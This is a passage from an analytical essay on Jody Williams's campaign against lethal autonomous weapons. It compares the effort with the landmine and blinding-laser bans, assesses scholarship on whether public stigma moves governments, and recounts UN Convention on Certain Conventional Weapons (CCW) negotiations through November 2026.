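She also argued that complexity was a reason for a ban. If the United States and Russia each programmed a swarm of autonomous jets, she told Mitra, neither would tell the other how its swarm worked, and nobody could predict what would happen when the two met in battle. Someone might also hack a swarm and send it elsewhere. This is a stronger reply than the comparison with nuclear physics. People can judge nuclear weapons by what they have already done, but much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about what they might do, and technical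 knowledge matters in judging that. In her swarm example, Williams accepts this and treats the uncertainty itself as a reason for caution.

Williams was right that talks can begin before negotiators settle a final definition. But a rough definition leaves hard cases, and she raised two herself: missile defences, which have to react faster than a person can, and a South Korean border sentry that she said could become autonomous at the flick of a switch. Asked whether defensive use would be legitimate, she replied, "It would depend," and added that weapons supposedly developed for defence too often end up being used for attack.

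Russell deals with missile defences more neatly. In *Issues in Science and Technology* he called them autonomous but not lethal, because they aim at missiles and not at people. A ban on *lethal* autonomous weapons would then exclude them but still cover the Korean sentry once someone had flicked the switch. But some air defences can also shoot down crewed aircraft, so the same machine could count as lethal or not depending on what it fired at.

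The governments may well have been stalling, but Williams's own account of their motives also makes it harder to dismiss the argument over definitions as just a ploy. If they wanted to keep their existing defensive systems out of a treaty, they had a real interest in the definition, because it would decide which weapons they could keep.

Williams also thought that talk of inevitability was meant to discourage opponents, and in the April article she called the word "disempowering". In her October statement, she argued that killer robots would be inevitable only if those opponents did nothing. She may be right about the effect of the word, but that doesn't show that the prediction is false. To argue that it was, she cited the precedent of blinding laser weapons, which states had banned in 1995, before any had appeared on a battlefield. She also warned that armies would begin to regard autonomous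 weapons as a military necessity once they had fielded them.

Since 2015, both the objection that a treaty would be "premature" and the precedent of the ban on blinding lasers have lost force. Russell cites a 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya, which said that Kargu drones had autonomously "hunted down" retreating fighters in 2020. If the weapons are already in use, a treaty is hardly premature, but it can no longer ban them before they are used, as the ban on blinding lasers did.

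## Whether public stigma brings governments to a treaty

Williams expects stigma to work against autonomous weapons because she believes it worked against landmines. She doesn't seem to have written this down as a theory, but the same steps recur in her interviews. Campaigners describe a weapon by what it does to people, and the public comes to find it disgusting. Governments then find delay embarrassing, and a core group of them supports a ban. If a single country can block the others in the official forum, the core group leaves and writes the treaty elsewhere.

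### How campaigners won the landmine treaty

Williams started as the only employee of a coalition of two organisations, one of American Vietnam veterans and one German. She told Democracy Now! that she recruited groups that already dealt with landmines. Human Rights Watch had documented the harm mines did, and the French group Handicap International worked with amputees. The landmine campaign launched in October 1992.

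At the time, most governments saw little wrong with landmines. Rosert and Sauer (2020), who compared the campaigns against landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, write that armies considered mines legal, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners published figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and drew attention to the harm to farmers and families. They also used studies showing that mines had a negligible effect on the outcome of wars. These studies gave them an argument besides disgust, because a general who believed the findings would expect to lose little by giving up mines.

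According to Rosert and Sauer, the campaign also presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". They don't say whether Williams knew of the data, but that portrayal is hard to reconcile with her rule against telling even white lies in a public campaign.

Campaigners then took the victims' case to the diplomats. Williams recalled becoming so angry at the Geneva talks that she told the negotiators she wanted to put their table in the biggest minefield in Cambodia and not show them the safe way out until they had agreed to a ban. To enter the negotiating room, delegates had to cross a simulated minefield that her colleagues had set up in front of it. Landmine survivors handed over a million signatures, and a clock on the wall counted new victims while the diplomats talked.

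None of this produced a ban in Geneva. Williams told Mitra that the attempt to get one through the CCW "went nowhere" and left the convention weaker. The treaty came from a separate process that Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, announced in 1996. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could make decisions by a two-thirds majority. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text. After 14 months of negotiations, governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

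Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, took the same route in 2008 after their own failure in the CCW. Williams concluded that consensus "really means dictatorship by one". She told Mitra that, in theory, governments could negotiate a treaty in her living room if she had a big enough house.

Williams told Amy Goodman that however long campaigners protest, nothing happens "if the governments don't write the treaty". Because the treaty also depended on governments, it is hard to say how much stigma achieved by itself. The United States had suspended exports of mines, Belgium had banned mines and Canada was willing to lead. Public disgust may have moved these governments, but so may evidence that mines had little military use. Rosert and Sauer suggest that the end of the Cold War also helped, because governments began to think more about the security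 of individuals and less about that of borders.

The best evidence for stigma comes from the years after the treaty was signed. Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that it had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and that even states outside the treaty tended to comply. Those states had no legal duty under it, so something else must have restrained them.

### Victims, money and military value

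When the campaign against autonomous weapons began, the weapons had no victims, so there were no survivors to hand over a petition. In *Jody Williams*, her 2014 interview, Adam Smith suggested that landmines were a weapon of the past and autonomous weapons were weapons of the future. Williams agreed, and added that landmines "weren't worth much money", while the new weapons meant billions of dollars for researchers and defence companies. She thought industry, not military need, was pushing much of the work.

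Armies have military reasons to want autonomous weapons, though. Rosert and Sauer report that supporters claim these weapons need fewer people, can operate without a communications link, and don't have to wait for a human decision. Opponents are therefore asking armies to give up speed that a rival may keep, whereas landmine campaigners could argue that armies would lose little by giving up mines.

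Autonomous weapons may already have victims, though the victims are hard to identify. A doctor can often tell that a patient has stepped on a mine, but a drone leaves the same wounds whether a person or a computer chose the target. An autonomous drone may also look just like one that a pilot controls.

Even in the best-known case, the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, it is uncertain whether the drones struck autonomously. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, report that the manufacturer denies the drone can do so and says a human stays in the loop. They add that it is difficult to establish afterwards which mode a weapon was in. Campaigners can show photographs of people killed by drones, but they often can't prove that a machine made the decision.

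Rosert and Sauer also think that stigma needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. It is much harder to make people feel disgust at autonomy than at a recognisable object such as a landmine, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that a soldier can use for one task and not for the next.

### The precedent of blinding lasers

States banned blinding lasers in 1995 without many victims or a famous public campaign to push them. Williams cited the ban to show that governments can act before a weapon spreads. It does show that, although it was slightly less pre-emptive than she suggested. Rosert and Sauer call it preventive but mention that some variants had already reached the battlefield.

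The ban on blinding lasers gives less support to the idea that public stigma moves governments. A first attempt in the 1970s lacked urgency because diplomats treated lasers as future weapons, while napalm was already doing terrible damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross took up the issue in 1989 and relied on expertise instead of shaming governments or mobilising the public. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects of the weapons. The United States initially opposed a ban but later led the support for one.

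Disgust played some part, because the case against blinding lasers included graphic accounts of damaged eyes, and people can easily imagine going blind. But officials and military lawyers mattered most. The campaign was also less coordinated than those against landmines and autonomous weapons.

The ban on blinding lasers also required armies to give up little. They could keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide munitions. American negotiators had secured a narrow text that covered only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and it excluded accidental injuries from other lasers. An equally narrow treaty on autonomous weapons might be easier to agree on, but it could leave many of the weapons that worry campaigners in service.

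The laser ban also came out of the CCW, under the consensus rule. In *PART II* Williams wrote that consensus "will never lead to dealing with autonomous weapons in any meaningful way". She may be right about these weapons, but the rule alone doesn't explain why, because the CCW can ban a weapon when the major military powers are willing to do without it.

### Whether the campaign chose the wrong strategy

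Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign had copied its predecessors too closely. The campaign argued that machines would be unable to tell civilians from soldiers, much as earlier campaigners had argued about mines. Better technology might one day weaken that argument. Rosert and Sauer preferred to argue that a machine that decides to kill people treats them as objects and violates their dignity, however accurately it aims.

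They also wanted to replace the demand for a ban with a positive duty to keep weapons under human control. States would then have to agree on what people must do instead of listing forbidden machines. Finally, they proposed staying in the CCW, challenging its custom of deciding by consensus and lobbying for a majority vote.

The argument from dignity is harder to refute by improving sensors, but it is also more abstract than a photograph of a missing leg. The proposal for a positive duty seems sound, and the campaign has since moved partway towards it by asking for rules on human control as well as prohibitions. Majority voting is the least promising proposal because the states that benefit from the veto have good reason to keep it.

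Solovyeva and Hynek go further and argue that strong stigma has backfired. As scientists, companies, officials and governments joined the cause, the campaign lost control of its message, which became inconsistent. Supporters also linked autonomous weapons to other fears, from weapons of mass destruction to the Terminator. Solovyeva and Hynek think this gave the public a distorted picture and made the call for a ban easier to dismiss. They recommend a debate led by experts, with the more modest aim of finding the minimum every state could accept.

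Talking about machines entirely beyond human control can make it easier for a government to say that it has none. In 2018 Russia proposed to define fully autonomous weapons as ones that operate "without any participation of an operator". A person still activates most real weapons and sets limits for them, so a treaty using that definition might cover almost nothing.

But Russia had a reason to want a narrow definition regardless of what campaigners said. Solovyeva and Hynek examined a selection of public statements. That is enough to show that the message was inconsistent, but not that the inconsistency prevented a treaty. Their list of supporters counts against the idea that stigma drove governments away. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, and by 2019 another 28 states had joined it, while China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. Most of these governments were in the Global South,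 and Austria was the only European Union member among them. The campaign had persuaded many governments, but few of those developing the weapons.

### From the first talks to November 2026

The campaign made a fast start. Williams told Smith that she was "startled" when governments agreed to talks only seven months after its launch. A year later she told Goodman that campaigners had forced governments to come together in Geneva within nine months. Governments actually met there about thirteen months after the launch, which was still quick.

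Progress then slowed. By April 2016 governments had held three rounds of informal talks, each about a week long, and Williams told Mitra that the approach of some governments was to "go slow and aim low". She hoped governments would at least set up a formal group of experts, which they did. The campaign wanted a treaty by 2021, but negotiations had not begun when Wareham wrote *Passing the Baton* that year. She counted nine diplomatic meetings and nearly 100 countries that had acknowledged the importance of human control.

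A lack of public support doesn't seem to have been the problem. The campaign drew heavily on surveys by the polling firm Ipsos, according to Solovyeva and Hynek, and in her Georgetown essay Williams cited a poll commissioned by the campaign in which 61 per cent of respondents supported a ban. But a majority can support a ban in a poll even if few of them care enough to press politicians about it. Stigma has to hurt a government politically, and support expressed only to a pollster doesn't. The milder answers in the Ipsos survey of January 2026 also suggest that much of the public feels unease rather than horror.

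Votes at the United Nations have a similar weakness. General Assembly resolutions do not create a treaty, and fewer states supported one than supported the resolution reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. At least 65 of those 163 states were missing from the campaign's list of 98 that wanted binding rules.

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after years of argument about definitions, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. Williams had called the disputes over definitions "ploys", and the CCW's meeting that November partly supports her. Member states had a definition to work from but still could not agree on whether to negotiate a treaty.

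A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but the account records the changes in wording in detail. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At around two on Saturday morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

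The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that states left open whether it will bind them. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Governments now have a mandate to draft a text, which they had lacked for more than a decade, but any one of them can still block the result.

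Embarrassment seems to have had little effect on Russia. Its delegates repeatedly objected or proposed minor changes on the final day, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report. Wareham had hoped that no government would want to look "pro-killer-robot", but a government can hold up a treaty by arguing about its wording without defending the weapons. Some of the bargaining also took place in private, so the public could not see who was blocking what.

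That night's negotiation also counts against Solovyeva and Hynek's argument. The majority kept lowering its demands, much as Solovyeva and Hynek had recommended, but Russia kept refusing. If exaggerated fears had been the main obstacle, more modest and technical wording should have helped.

The one step left in Williams's strategy is to leave the CCW. In her Georgetown essay, she predicted that a treaty would end up outside the United Nations unless the CCW changed course, and suggested that national bans and moratoria could build momentum in the meantime. Løvold now thinks states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Around 100 governments want binding rules, which is enough to write a treaty, but one of them would have to convene the negotiations, as Canada did in 1996.

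It is less certain that such a treaty would restrain the countries that make the weapons. The landmine treaty influenced some governments that never signed it, but they were giving up a cheap weapon of doubtful value. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent, because campaigners won it with the help of states that had no nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers stayed out. Autonomous weapons are closer to nuclear weapons than to landmines in one respect, which is that the states developing them believe they will need them.

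### What the campaign caused and what the name caused

Rosert and Sauer report that almost all governments agree that civil society, through the campaign, put autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda. This is good evidence, since many of those governments had no wish to flatter campaigners. The scientists' earlier warnings had also brought little diplomatic response.

Wareham's account suggests a more modest version of the claim. She wrote that the campaigners soon found themselves "pushing on an open door". Government officials, including serving military officers, asked where the campaign had been, and she learned of fierce debates inside the Pentagon about replacing soldiers with machines. The campaign probably gave these officials an occasion for talks that some of them already wanted. That would explain why governments agreed to talk so quickly but took so long over a treaty,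 which far fewer powerful governments wanted.

If public opposition did influence governments, the name probably did not produce that opposition, judging by Carpenter's survey experiment on Duck of Minerva. The name could have helped indirectly by attracting reporters, and Rosert and Sauer believe it resonated with the media and the public. But they call it a "double-edged sword", because its "sci-fi-feel" also helped opponents dismiss the talks as premature speculation about future weapons.

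Neither effect seems to have been decisive. Wareham recalled that media pundits derided the name immediately, yet governments agreed to talks within months. The campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers won bans using plain names for the weapons. In November 2026 Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and it would presumably have done so whatever the campaign was called.
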